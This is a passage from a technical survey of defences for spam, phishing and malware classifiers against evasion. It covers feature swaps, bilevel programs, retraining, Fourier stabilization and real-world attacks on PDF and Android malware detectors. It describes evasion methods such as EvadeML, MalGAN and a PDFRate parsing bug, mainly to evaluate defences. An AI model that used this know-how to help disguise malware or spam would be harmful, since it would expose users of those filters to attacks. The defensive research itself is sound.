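The usual evasion cost is the sum of the costs of all the switched features. If a spammer replaces "money" with "cash", that counts as two switches, one removal and one addition, although the email's pitch is the same. Li and Vorobeychik drew attention to this kind of replacement in 2014 and named it feature cross-substitution. It also occurs outside text. A malicious script can copy a file with either of two Unix commands, so a detector that looks for only one of them is easy to evade.

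To model such swaps, they give each feature i a class Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it. The cost of sending x′ instead of x becomes

cost(x′) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|,

where the minimum runs over the features j in Fᵢ that differ between x and x′, and a feature with no such j adds nothing. In the "money" example, the new email has "cash" where the old one had "money", so both terms are 0 and the swap is free. That probably goes too far, since a misspelled or unusual word may put off the victim. The truth presumably lies between this cost and the ordinary one. On the Enron emails, attacks cost much less under the new measure, and the gap grew with the size of the classes.

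Swaps matter most when a filter uses few features. Designers usually drop features that carry little information, because a classifier with too many can overfit its training data. But an attacker can then replace a word the filter uses with one it doesn't. Li and Vorobeychik tested this on Enron emails, the Ling-spam email collection and a set of web advertisements. They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between malicious and benign examples, and trained four kinds of classifier on the top-ranked ones. For Enron, they kept between 5 and 1,000 of the 3,000 features.

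On unaltered mail, adding features stopped reducing the error after a certain point. The best number of features tended to be higher once the simulated attackers responded. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the remaining error.

A simple remedy is to merge each class into one feature, which is present if any of its members is. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the filter's input unchanged. On the Enron data, this often beat two earlier methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where an ordinary support vector machine already made few errors. Merging also discards information. If spammers mostly write "money" and honest senders mostly write "cash", the merged feature no longer reflects that difference.

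### Writing the attackers into the training problem

Li and Vorobeychik's main proposal was to choose the weights of a linear classifier while taking every attacker's reply into account. The defender minimises

α · (loss on benign emails) + (1 − α) · (loss on malicious emails after the attackers reply) + λ Σ |wⱼ|.

The loss on an email is 0 if its score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The number α sets how much false alarms matter compared with missed attacks. The last term is the same penalty as in the lasso, so it pushes weights to 0 and keeps the classifier sparse. Dropping a feature now reduces the penalty but makes evasion easier, and the program balances these two effects.

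This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. For each attacker, a set of 0/1 variables marks which of the candidate emails the attacker sends. Another 0/1 variable, rₐ, is 1 if candidate a passes the filter. The program then requires, for every candidate a,

cost of the email sent ≤ cost of a + M(1 − rₐ),

where M is a very large number. If a passes, the email sent can't cost more than a does. If the filter flags a, the right side is huge and the constraint has no effect. The program must also limit the choice to emails that pass, because a flagged email could otherwise meet this condition just by being cheap. An attacker whose cheapest evasion exceeds the budget sends the original.

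The score of the email sent is still a product of two unknowns, the weight wⱼ and the 0/1 variable z that marks the email. A new variable m replaces the product, with

−Mz ≤ m ≤ Mz and wⱼ − M(1 − z) ≤ m ≤ wⱼ + M(1 − z).

The first pair of inequalities forces m to be 0 when z is 0, and the second pair forces m to equal wⱼ when z is 1. The whole program is then linear. The same program could train a weighted sum of parities instead of a weighted sum of single features.

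Li and Vorobeychik shrink the program in two ways. They group the malicious emails into 100 clusters and treat each cluster's average as one attacker, and they add candidate emails by constraint generation. In their tests, 80 to 100 clusters gave an error close to the lowest reached with any number of clusters, and took much less time than using more.

The resulting classifiers had lower error than all the alternatives on all three datasets. As Li and Vorobeychik gave the attackers more queries, the program kept more features, which fits the earlier finding about dropping them. But the attackers in the main comparison were weak, with only 5 or 10 test messages each, whereas the median attack in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment needed at least 10,000 against much larger filters. In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik extended the program to attackers who want the best trade-off between score and cost.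 They also compared it with a support vector machine whose penalty was chosen to resist this kind of change, and the bilevel program did better.

The 2018 paper describes the method as exact, while the 2014 paper claims only a local optimum. The 2014 claim seems safer, because constraint generation reaches the true optimum only if it finds each attacker's best reply, and both papers use approximate searches for that step.

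The program also grows quickly. With 100 attackers, 1,000 candidate emails and 30 features, it needs 3 million variables m. Li and colleagues reported in 2016 that it could handle only 10 to 30 features. This is a serious problem for a defense against swaps, because a filter that uses 30 words leaves an attacker thousands of others to swap in.

### Retraining on the evasions

Retraining avoids the large program. The defender trains a classifier in the ordinary way, computes an evasion for each malicious email, adds them to the training set with the label "malicious", and trains again. The process stops when a round produces no new evasions. With Boolean features it must stop eventually, for the same reason as constraint generation.

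For example, suppose the defender can choose only how many of the three toy signs an email needs for the filter to flag it. The training set has 20 phishing emails with all three signs, and honest emails of which 5 have two signs, 5 have one and many have none. As before, removing the link costs the phisher 3, the wording 1 and the sender 2, and each delivered email is worth 5.

| Round | Rule with the fewest training errors | Errors | Phishers' reply |
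|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag three signs | 0 | remove the wording |
| 2 | flag two or more | 5 | keep only the link |
| 3 | flag one or more | 10 | send the original |

The last reply is already in the training set, so retraining stops. The final rule raises 10 false alarms and misses no phishing. Of the three rules, it makes the fewest errors once the phishers respond.

Li and colleagues proved a general guarantee for this procedure, that it minimises an upper bound on the loss the classifier will suffer under attack. When retraining stops, the training set contains every attacker's best reply to the final classifier. The training loss includes the loss on those replies, so it is at least as large as the loss under attack.

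The limit can be too high, because the training set accumulates several versions of each attack although each attacker sends only one. If the number of honest emails with one sign in the example rises from 5 to 30, then in the third round flagging emails with one or more signs causes 35 errors, and flagging those with two or more causes 25 (5 false alarms and 20 missed emails). Flagging only emails with all three signs seems to cause 40 errors, because it misses both altered versions of each phishing email. Retraining therefore settles on flagging two or more signs. But if only emails with all three signs were flagged, each phisher would send just one altered version, so that rule would actually make 20 errors.

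The guarantee also depends on the defender keeping all the added emails. It can fail if the defender removes some to restore the original balance of malicious and legitimate mail, or mixes the attacks into the individual steps of training, as researchers on image classifiers often do.

It also assumes that the defender finds each attacker's best reply. Li and colleagues search for that reply with coordinate greedy, which switches one feature at a time, and they give a weaker guarantee that allows for occasional failures. If there are 1,000 malicious emails and the search misses the best attack 1% of the time, then with 95% probability the limit rises by at most about 19 errors. This is reassuring only if the failure rate is that low, and coordinate greedy can fail almost every time on some rules.

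PAD-SMA, the Android malware defence from the first section, is trained with a mixture of gradient-based attacks. It resisted attacks of that general type but not the one that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed for binary features.

### How well retraining works

The experiments on retraining are encouraging within these limits. Li and colleagues tested it on Enron email with 30 binary features, few enough for the bilevel program to handle, and found that it did almost as well as the bilevel program in far less time. Retraining usually needed 5 to 20 rounds. With 2,000 binary features, it made naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network all much harder to evade.

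Retraining can help even if the defender doesn't know the attacker's costs exactly. It helped in one test where the defender assumed that the cost of an attack grew exponentially with the distance between the original and altered emails, when it actually grew with the square of the distance. It also helped in a test where the attacker could swap equivalent features but the defender's model ignored this.

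Li and colleagues also replaced the computed attacks with a model of how people behave. In an earlier experiment, participants had tried to rewrite ten spam and phishing emails to evade a filter, and did much worse than the automated attacks. A filter retrained on the model's evasions caught more of the emails that the participants had written. These results suggest that optimised attacks overstate the danger from many real attackers, although ten emails is a very small sample.

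Retraining seems to have little effect on accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the published comparison, which used handwritten digits with continuous features, retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the originals on such inputs and were sometimes better. Spam filters might lose more accuracy, because the evasions that retraining adds are designed to look like legitimate mail.

### An attacker who chooses a distribution

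In the bilevel program, the solver chooses the weights and the marked emails together, so when two evasions are equally good for the attacker, the solver can pick the one that harms the defender less. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the attacker sends the most harmful of its equally good options, so the defender prepares for that one.

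Benfield and colleagues also have the attacker choose how often each word should appear, rather than alter individual emails. A program then generates emails at those frequencies. For each word in each email, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and includes or omits the word depending on whether the number exceeds a cut-off that the attacker sets. Benfield and colleagues replace the sudden jump at this cut-off with a steep but smooth curve, so that they can use derivatives. The method then looks for weights and frequencies that satisfy a system of equations. With 1,000 words, the system has 5,000 equations and 3,001 unknowns.

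Every optimum that meets certain technical conditions satisfies these equations, but other points may too, so a solution may not be optimal for either side.

Benfield and colleagues trained filters on the oldest 2,000 messages in each of two collections and tested them on later years. The first collection had 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, and the second had about 3.2 million Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014, some of them fake. Their score is 0 for any filter that gives every message the same label. They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression and a 2011 method by Brückner and Scheffer, which assumes that the attacker has a single best reply.

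On email, the new method was no better than logistic regression up to 2001, and generally worse. From 2003 on, at least one version of it beat the 2011 method every year. On reviews, the 2011 method did better than the new one from 2004 to 2006, but every version of the new method beat it from 2012 to 2014.

The versions differ in how many generated messages they add, from 5% to 25% of the number of malicious training messages. Adding 5% or 7.5% usually worked best. A defender has to choose this number before seeing the later mail, so "at least one version" overstates what the defender could have achieved. The results also depended heavily on where the search started, and starting from word frequencies in real messages was the most reliable.

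It isn't clear how much the pessimistic assumption contributed to the improvement, which may come from the other changes to the model. Benfield and colleagues prove that the attacker can have more than one best reply, but the two replies in their proof generate identical emails, so the choice between them can't affect the defender. The generator also treats each word independently, so it can make "money" rarer and "cash" more common, but it can't replace one with the other within an email.

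### Fourier stabilization

Raviv and colleagues directly change the weights of a trained neural network. They treat each neuron in the first layer as a linear classifier and try to move its boundary, the set of points where its score equals its threshold, further from the inputs. The method uses features that are either +1 or −1, and in this example +1 means "present".

Distance here means the total change in all the features. Switching one feature moves an input by 2, and setting a feature to 0 (which Raviv and colleagues call an erasure) moves it by 1. If only the distance to the boundary matters, the best move is to change the feature with the largest weight, so

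distance from z to the boundary = |w·z − θ| / (largest |wᵢ|),

where θ is the threshold. The toy detector with weights of 3, 2 and 2 has a threshold of zero in this notation. Replacing the weights with 1, 1 and 1 gives the following distances, where each row covers two of the eight inputs:

| Input | Distance with weights (3, 2, 2) | Distance with weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| all three signs have the same value | 7/3 | 3 |
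| the link differs from the other two | 1/3 | 1 |
| the wording differs | 1 | 1 |
| the sender differs | 1 | 1 |
| average | 7/6 | 3/2 |

The decision is the same on all eight inputs, and the average distance has risen by more than a quarter.

To find the best weights in general, let h(z) be the neuron's original decision, +1 or −1, and let v be the new weights, scaled so that the largest has an absolute value of 1. Raviv and colleagues maximise the average of

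(v·z − θ) · h(z).

This is the distance to the new boundary, counted as negative wherever the new decision differs from the old one. Plancherel's identity states that the average product of two functions is the sum of the products of their Fourier coefficients. It follows from the same cancellation as Parseval's identity, which is the special case where the two functions are equal. The linear function v·z − θ has only single-feature coefficients and a constant, so the average is

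Σ vᵢ ĥᵢ − θ ĥ₀,

where ĥᵢ is the coefficient of feature i in the decision and ĥ₀ is the constant. Each vᵢ must lie between −1 and 1, and each appears in only one term. The sum is therefore largest when every vᵢ has an absolute value of 1 and the same sign as ĥᵢ. For a linear classifier, ĥᵢ has the same sign as the original weight if the feature ever affects the decision, so nobody has to compute the coefficients. Each weight simply becomes +1 or −1. In the toy case, the three coefficients are ½ each, and their sum is the new average distance of 3/2.

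The threshold has to stay fixed, apart from the scaling. If the method could also change the threshold, it would push the boundary infinitely far away and give every input the same label.

### What a larger distance buys

Raviv and colleagues prove that stabilization with a fixed threshold never reduces a neuron's average distance to its decision boundary. But a larger distance doesn't necessarily make real evasions harder. In the toy example, the old and new detectors make the same decision on every email, so an attacker who can only switch features needs the same changes as before. The larger distance matters only for inputs with fractional values. When all three signs are present, the shortest path to the old boundary moves the link to −4/3, which is past the value for "absent".

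For a single classifier, attacks that switch features become harder only if some decisions change. Suppose a classifier has five features with weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a threshold of zero. Its decision follows the first feature unless the other four all oppose it. Stabilization turns this rule into a majority vote of the five features. The average number of switches needed to change the decision rises from 1.06 to 1.44, but the new rule disagrees with the old one on a quarter of all inputs.

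Raviv and colleagues bound this disagreement. With n features, the share of inputs on which the decision changes is at most

1.5 · (0.47/√n + √(0.22/n + 0.8γ)).

For a threshold of zero, γ is the stabilized neuron's average distance minus the sum of the |ĥᵢ|, divided by √n, and it is 0 in the toy example. The proof approximates the sum of many random features by a normal distribution, so the bound is useful only when n is large. In the five-feature example, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. Even if γ is 0, the bound allows up to 12% of decisions to change with 135 features and up to 4.5% with 961.

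The later layers of a neural network depend on how strongly each neuron reacts as well as on the sign of its score, so the weights can affect the attack even when no neuron's decision changes. But the proofs cover only individual neurons, so experiments are needed to test whether the whole network becomes harder to evade.

### Choosing neurons and testing the network

Stabilizing the whole first layer can reduce accuracy too much, so the defender sets a minimum accuracy and looks for the set of neurons whose stabilization gives the greatest robustness without going below that minimum. Attacking the network again for every possible set would take too long, so Raviv and colleagues estimate each set's benefit by adding up the increases in distance for its individual neurons.

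They tried stabilizing neurons greedily, either in order of this increase or in order of the increase per unit of accuracy lost. The first, simpler order worked considerably better, and it is also fast because it never changes. If accuracy only falls as more neurons are stabilized, a binary search finds where to stop in about 10 accuracy checks for a layer of 1,024 neurons.

The tests used two sets of PDF files, some of them malware, and a set of 33,776 social media posts labeled for hate speech. "Robust accuracy" in the table is the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly after an attack.

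| Dataset | Features | Accuracy without attack | Attack | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFRate | 135 | 98% | fractional changes, total up to 10 | nearly 0 | 70% |
| PDFRate | 135 | 98% | switching features | 0 | 60% |
| Hidost | 961 | 99% | either | nearly 0 | 60% |
| Hate Speech | 200 | 88% minimum | fractional changes, total up to 1 | 30% | nearly 70% |

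The improvement on PDF malware is large, and accuracy falls very little. The last row is less impressive than it looks because its attacks use inputs that no real post could produce. Adding or removing one word counts as a change of 2, but the attacker is limited to a total of 1. Raviv and colleagues describe the overall effect on this dataset as small. Networks with ReLU neurons, whose output is 0 below a threshold and rises steadily above it, improved less, and on hate speech they didn't improve at all.

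Stabilization can also follow adversarial training, which, much like retraining, trains the network on attacked inputs. On Hidost, the network's robust accuracy for changes of up to 24 was about 20% after four passes of adversarial training, and stabilization raised it to 80%. Stabilization helped at least a little in every combination that Raviv and colleagues tried.

Both attacks follow gradients, so some of the measured improvement may not be real. Larger weights can push a neuron's output so close to its maximum or minimum that the gradient almost disappears. Gradient attacks then fail more often, even if changing a few features would still evade the classifier. An exact search on a small network would show how much of the improvement is real, but the published tests don't include one.

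### The assumption of uniform inputs

Like the rest of the Fourier theory, this derivation assumes uniform inputs. Raviv and colleagues point to their results on real data, and also suggest choosing features that more nearly satisfy the assumption. If the raw measurements follow a joint normal distribution, the designer can combine them into uncorrelated quantities and record whether each is above its average. The resulting yes-or-no features are independent, and each is present half the time.

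This would work only for some detectors, since word features are already yes-or-no and don't follow a normal distribution. Each new feature may also depend on all the raw measurements, so an attacker could switch many features at once by changing a single measurement. The number of switched features would then be a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

Much of the argument holds even when inputs aren't uniformly distributed. For any distribution, the average of (v·z − θ) · h(z) is still a sum with one term per feature, so the best weight for feature i is the sign of the average of zᵢh(z), which a defender can estimate from real inputs. The proof that the average distance doesn't fall also holds.

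But this sign may differ from the original weight's sign. Suppose a word slightly lowers an email's score but nearly always appears with a strong sign of phishing. Most emails with the word are flagged, so its average is positive even though its weight is negative. Copying the signs of the weights, as the published method does, would not maximise the average distance on real mail in that case. The bound on lost accuracy does depend on the inputs being uniformly distributed, so a defender should measure the loss on real data, as Raviv and colleagues did when choosing neurons.

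### Which method suits which defender?

The methods differ most in what they need and how far they scale:

| Method | Type of classifier | What the defender needs | Number of features | Effect on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel integer program | sparse linear | training data and a model of the attacker's costs | 10 to 30 | part of the objective, through the loss on benign mail |
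| Retraining | any | training data and a way to compute attacks | 2,000 in tests | little or none, measured on digits |
| Attacker who picks a distribution | logistic regression in tests | training data and a good starting point | 1,000 in tests | generally worse on email from the early years |
| Fourier stabilization | neural network with Boolean inputs | the trained weights, and some data to choose neurons | up to 961 in tests | limited by the minimum accuracy that the defender sets |

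These accuracy figures come from different data and different attacks, so they don't show which method loses the least accuracy. Retraining looks like the best starting point for most spam or malware filters, because it works with any classifier and performed nearly as well as the bilevel program in the one setting where both could run. The bilevel program is still useful for checking the results of retraining on small problems.

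Stabilization is attractive when the original training data is confidential or no longer available. But its weights of +1 or −1 don't distinguish a feature that an attacker can change with no effort from one whose removal would break the malware. Retraining can use that difference, because the attacks it adds to the training set depend on how difficult each change is.

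## Do the results hold for real spam, phishing and malware filters?

The attacks computed so far switch features in a vector, but a real attacker has to edit an email or a program. Researchers call a change to the vector a feature-space attack, and a change to the email, file or app itself a problem-space or realizable attack. Results about feature-space attacks don't automatically carry over to problem-space attacks, because some vectors match no possible email, some edits stop the email or program from doing what the attacker wants, and a single edit can switch several features at once.

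### What a real attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe four kinds of constraint on a real attack:

- **Available edits.** An attacker may be able to add code to an app but not remove any safely.
- **Preserved behaviour.** The altered program must still do its job. No method can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests.
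- **Plausibility.** The result should look normal to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The edit must survive steps such as the removal of unused code.

An integer program can express many limits on the available edits, but plausibility usually needs a human judge.

Real edits also have side effects. To add one feature to an app, an attacker may have to add supporting code that changes other features too. These extra changes can raise or lower the app's score, so the filter may flag the finished app even if the feature vector the attacker planned would have passed.

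Pierazzi and colleagues prove that, if every real edit satisfies the feature-space constraints, a real evasion can exist only if the feature-space problem has a solution. So if the integer program shows that no permitted vector passes the filter, no real evasion exists. If a permitted vector does pass, a real evasion is guaranteed only if the attacker can produce every permitted vector, as is roughly true of the pixels in an image.

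The minimum cost from the program is also a lower bound on the real cost, provided that every edit costs at least as much as the program assigns to the features that edit switches. This condition can fail. Suppose a single edit removes both the urgent wording and the unknown sender from the toy email, at a cost of 2. The minimum real cost of evasion is then 2, but a program that adds a separate cost for each sign gives 3.

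The remedy is to charge for edits instead of features. Let rₖ be 1 if the attacker makes edit k and 0 otherwise. For a feature i that the original email has and that edits can only remove, the program requires

x′ᵢ ≤ 1 − rₖ for every edit k that removes it, and x′ᵢ ≥ 1 − Σ rₖ, summed over those edits.

The feature then disappears exactly when the attacker makes at least one of those edits. To write these constraints, the defender must know which features each edit switches. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to work out all the side effects of edits in advance. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) report doing this efficiently for Drebin features with their own set of edits.

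### Learning which combinations can occur

Designers often turn a category with ten values into ten yes-or-no features. Exactly one of them is present in any real input, so only 10 of the 1,024 possible vectors can occur. The Fourier coefficients are computed by averaging over all 1,024 vectors with equal weight, including the 1,014 that cannot occur.

The designer knows that rule, but other rules have to be learned from data. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned such rules for two data sets and measured how often standard attacks break them. One set contained network connections, some of them malicious, described by 11 features. The other contained 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones, described by 10 features.

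Their learning method, which comes from Leslie Valiant, starts with every possible rule of the form "at least one of these conditions holds" and discards each rule that a real example breaks. Suppose there are two features, and every real example has both or neither. An example with neither eliminates the rule "at least one is present", and an example with both eliminates "at least one is absent". The two remaining rules mean that each feature implies the other. On the real data, the method left 1,995 rules for web pages and 5,330 for network connections.

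Sheatsley and colleagues then attacked classifiers with full knowledge of how they worked. They used projected gradient descent, which changes many features at each step. Up to 82% of the altered examples broke at least one rule. They used a solver to look for repairs that changed up to a fifth of an example's features, but it could not repair about 40% of the attack's examples on the phishing data. Sheatsley and colleagues counted the unrepaired examples as correctly classified, reasoning that no such page could exist. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

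Much of this protection depends on the attack ignoring the rules. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes one feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for gradient descent, and the solver could make nearly all of them comply. These constraints may therefore hinder an attacker who switches a few whole features much less than the 82% suggests.

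Learned rules can also be wrong, because a combination missing from the data may still be possible. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training examples alone, 0.45% of new web pages and 1.7% of new network connections broke them, even though nobody had altered these to evade a classifier. An attacker has more reason to try combinations that nobody has used before.

The method must be changed to suit a filter with only Boolean features. Each published rule involves every feature. If all the features are Boolean, such a rule excludes exactly one vector, so the rules consistent with the data would together exclude every vector missing from the data. With thirty features, there are also about a billion rules to check. Rules about two features at a time largely avoid both problems. Thirty features give only 1,740 of them, and each excludes a quarter of all vectors, so the data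 are more likely to contain a counterexample to a false rule.

### Constraints as linear inequalities

Rules like these fit directly into the evasion integer program. "At least one of these conditions holds" becomes a sum that must be at least 1. The sum contains x′ᵢ for each condition that a feature is present, and 1 − x′ᵢ for each condition that a feature is absent. For two features, the common cases are:

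| Rule | Inequality |
|---|---|
| at least one is present | x′₁ + x′₂ ≥ 1 |
| at most one is present | x′₁ + x′₂ ≤ 1 |
| the first implies the second | x′₁ ≤ x′₂ |

Consider the toy detector with a threshold of 1.5 and a phishing email that has all three signs. Suppose that the company's mail system corrects mismatched links in mail from known senders. An email can then have a mismatched link only if its sender is unknown, so x′₁ ≤ x′₃. Suppose also that the phisher needs either the link or the urgent wording to fool anyone, so x′₁ + x′₂ ≥ 1. The detector passes emails with at most one sign, which leaves four candidates:

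| Signs left | Cost | Does it satisfy both rules? |
|---|---|---|
| link | 3 | no, the link needs an unknown sender |
| sender | 4 | no, the email fools nobody |
| wording | 5 | yes |
| none | 6 | no, the email fools nobody |

The two rules raise the minimum cost of evasion from 3 to 5. If a delivered email is worth 4.5 to the phisher, evasion is no longer worthwhile, and the detector catches the original email. A defender who left the rules out would think a threshold of 0.5 was necessary and accept more false alarms for no benefit.

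A false rule has the opposite effect. Suppose the link and the wording always occur together in the defender's sample, and the defender adds only the learned rule x′₁ = x′₂. The program then gives a minimum cost of 4, for the email with just an unknown sender. But the phisher can keep the link and drop the wording and the unknown sender, which costs 3.

Constraints also affect the choice of search method. In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the rules at every step of the attack, which sometimes confined it to a small region around the original input. Coordinate greedy can get stuck in the same way because it changes one feature at a time. If an email must have exactly one of the features "in English" and "in French", translating it changes both, and changing only one gives an impossible email. An integer program avoids this problem because it can change both features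 at once.

### Conserved features in PDF malware

Tong and colleagues tested whether defences trained on altered vectors can stop attacks on real files. Their main attack was EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF. It then runs the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated system, to check whether they still behave maliciously.

They retrained detectors on EvadeML's files, on vectors altered by coordinate greedy, or on vectors altered the same way but with the conserved features held fixed. An attacker can't change these features individually without breaking the malware. In a PDF, they include the parts that contain or start its embedded script.

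Tong and colleagues found a malicious file's conserved features by deleting each part of the file in turn and running the rest in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they replaced the deleted part with one from a harmless PDF and tested again. If the behaviour was still missing, they marked the corresponding feature as conserved.

The conserved features differed from file to file, so a further step combined them into one list. It dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. This left 8 conserved features out of 6,087 in SL2013, 7 out of 961 in Hidost, and 4 out of 135 in a Boolean version of PDFRate. SL2013 and Hidost use a PDF's structure, while PDFRate uses its content and metadata, such as its author.

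The table shows the share of 100 new malicious PDFs that EvadeML failed to disguise:

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained on altered vectors | Altered vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, Boolean | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

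For the two structural detectors, training on altered vectors helped but left a large gap, and holding seven or eight features fixed closed most or all of it. Tong and colleagues were surprised that the Boolean version of PDFRate resisted every EvadeML attack without retraining, while the real-valued version was almost defenceless. One possible reason is that a Boolean feature changes only when the count reaches or leaves zero.

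Ordinary feature selection misses most of the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a sparse linear method to choose 8 features for SL2013, only 3 of them were conserved. Many features that separate malicious files from harmless ones reflect an attacker's carelessness, such as leaving out the author's name, and are easy to change. The conserved features aren't enough by themselves. A detector that used only SL2013's eight resisted every EvadeML attack, but at a false alarm rate of 4% it missed 11% of ordinary malware.

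Retraining on EvadeML's files looks best for SL2013, but the protection didn't extend to other attacks. MalGAN evaded most of the EvadeML-resistant detectors every time, but never evaded those trained on altered feature vectors with the conserved features fixed. MalGAN produces feature vectors rather than PDFs, but Tong and colleagues treat it as realistic because it only adds features.

The assumption that conserved features can't change was sometimes false. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that hid these features from the detector by exploiting a bug in how a version of PDFRate reads files. A detector that relied on the conserved features alone caught none of the files, while the retrained Boolean detector, which also used the other features, caught 98% of them. An evasion integer program with the conserved features fixed would have missed this attack, and its minimum cost would not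 have been a valid lower bound.

These results support feature-space defences in general more than parity methods, because the defence tested was retraining with a local search. The PDFs all came from one archive. Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments could be conserved features in spam, but they didn't test this.

### Android apps that still have to run

Pierazzi and colleagues tested real attacks on two Android malware classifiers, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. One was the original Drebin classifier, which is linear, and the other was a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. They evaded both, and altering an app took a few minutes on average. They also found that a limit on the number of changed features matters less for real attacks than researchers who study attacks in feature space assume,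 because an attacker who can easily add unnecessary features has no strong reason to add only a few.

Scano and colleagues dispute how well such attacks work in practice. They found that earlier methods often produced apps that couldn't be built or no longer behaved as intended. Most earlier studies had checked little more than whether an altered app installed and started, which is weak evidence that malware running in the background still works. Scano and colleagues ran the original and altered apps on a physical phone and compared their behaviour.

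Even with this stricter test, they report high evasion rates against four research detectors that use different kinds of features. Their altered apps also triggered about half as many detections from the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. Having to keep an app working therefore makes evasion harder than earlier success rates imply, but it doesn't make these detectors safe.

### What current filters use

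Boolean features are still common in Android malware research. According to *Trust Under Siege* (2025), most work on classifying Android malware uses either Drebin's Boolean features or those of MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid's features are numbers that describe how often a call to one group of library functions follows a call to another in an app's code.

The competition described in *DeepTrust* has separate tracks for the two kinds of attack. In the feature-space track, an attacker may flip up to 100 of the roughly 1.5 million Boolean features. In the other track, attackers alter actual apps, and defenders may choose their own features. Both tracks exclude any detector that flags more than 1% of harmless apps.

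The parity method applies directly to Boolean features, but with this many, a defender would first have to select a small subset. Call frequencies and other numerical features need cut-offs to make them Boolean. The resulting program describes a simplified detector, so any evasion of it needs to be checked against the original detector.

Commercial filters are harder to describe because their makers publish few details. Google announced in 2023 that Gmail's spam filter had adopted RETVec, a small neural network that turns each word into a list of real numbers, called an embedding. A misspelled word gets an embedding similar to that of the correctly spelled word. Such a filter has no natural yes-or-no features at its input.

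A defender could turn an embedding into Boolean features by applying cut-offs to its numbers, but changing one word can shift many of those numbers and so switch many features. The number of switched features would then be a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Which features an edit switches may also depend on the rest of the text, so the defender can't simply list them for each edit.

Another option is to expand the score around one email, as SPEX does for language models. This shows which words an attacker could blank out to lower the score, but it doesn't cover adding words or rewriting the email completely.

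A language model can also supply the features by answering a fixed list of questions, such as whether an email asks for money. The parity method can then analyse the rule that combines the answers. But the model's answers may be wrong. A scammer has to ask for money, but might change the model's answer by rephrasing the request, much as the PDFRate bug hid features that the malware still had.

The published tests of parity methods do not show whether the methods are useful in practice. Duan tested classifiers on archived records, with no attacker adapting to them. Raviv and colleagues tested their stabilized networks under attack, but the attacks changed feature vectors, not working PDFs or readable posts. Neither method was tested in a deployed filter.
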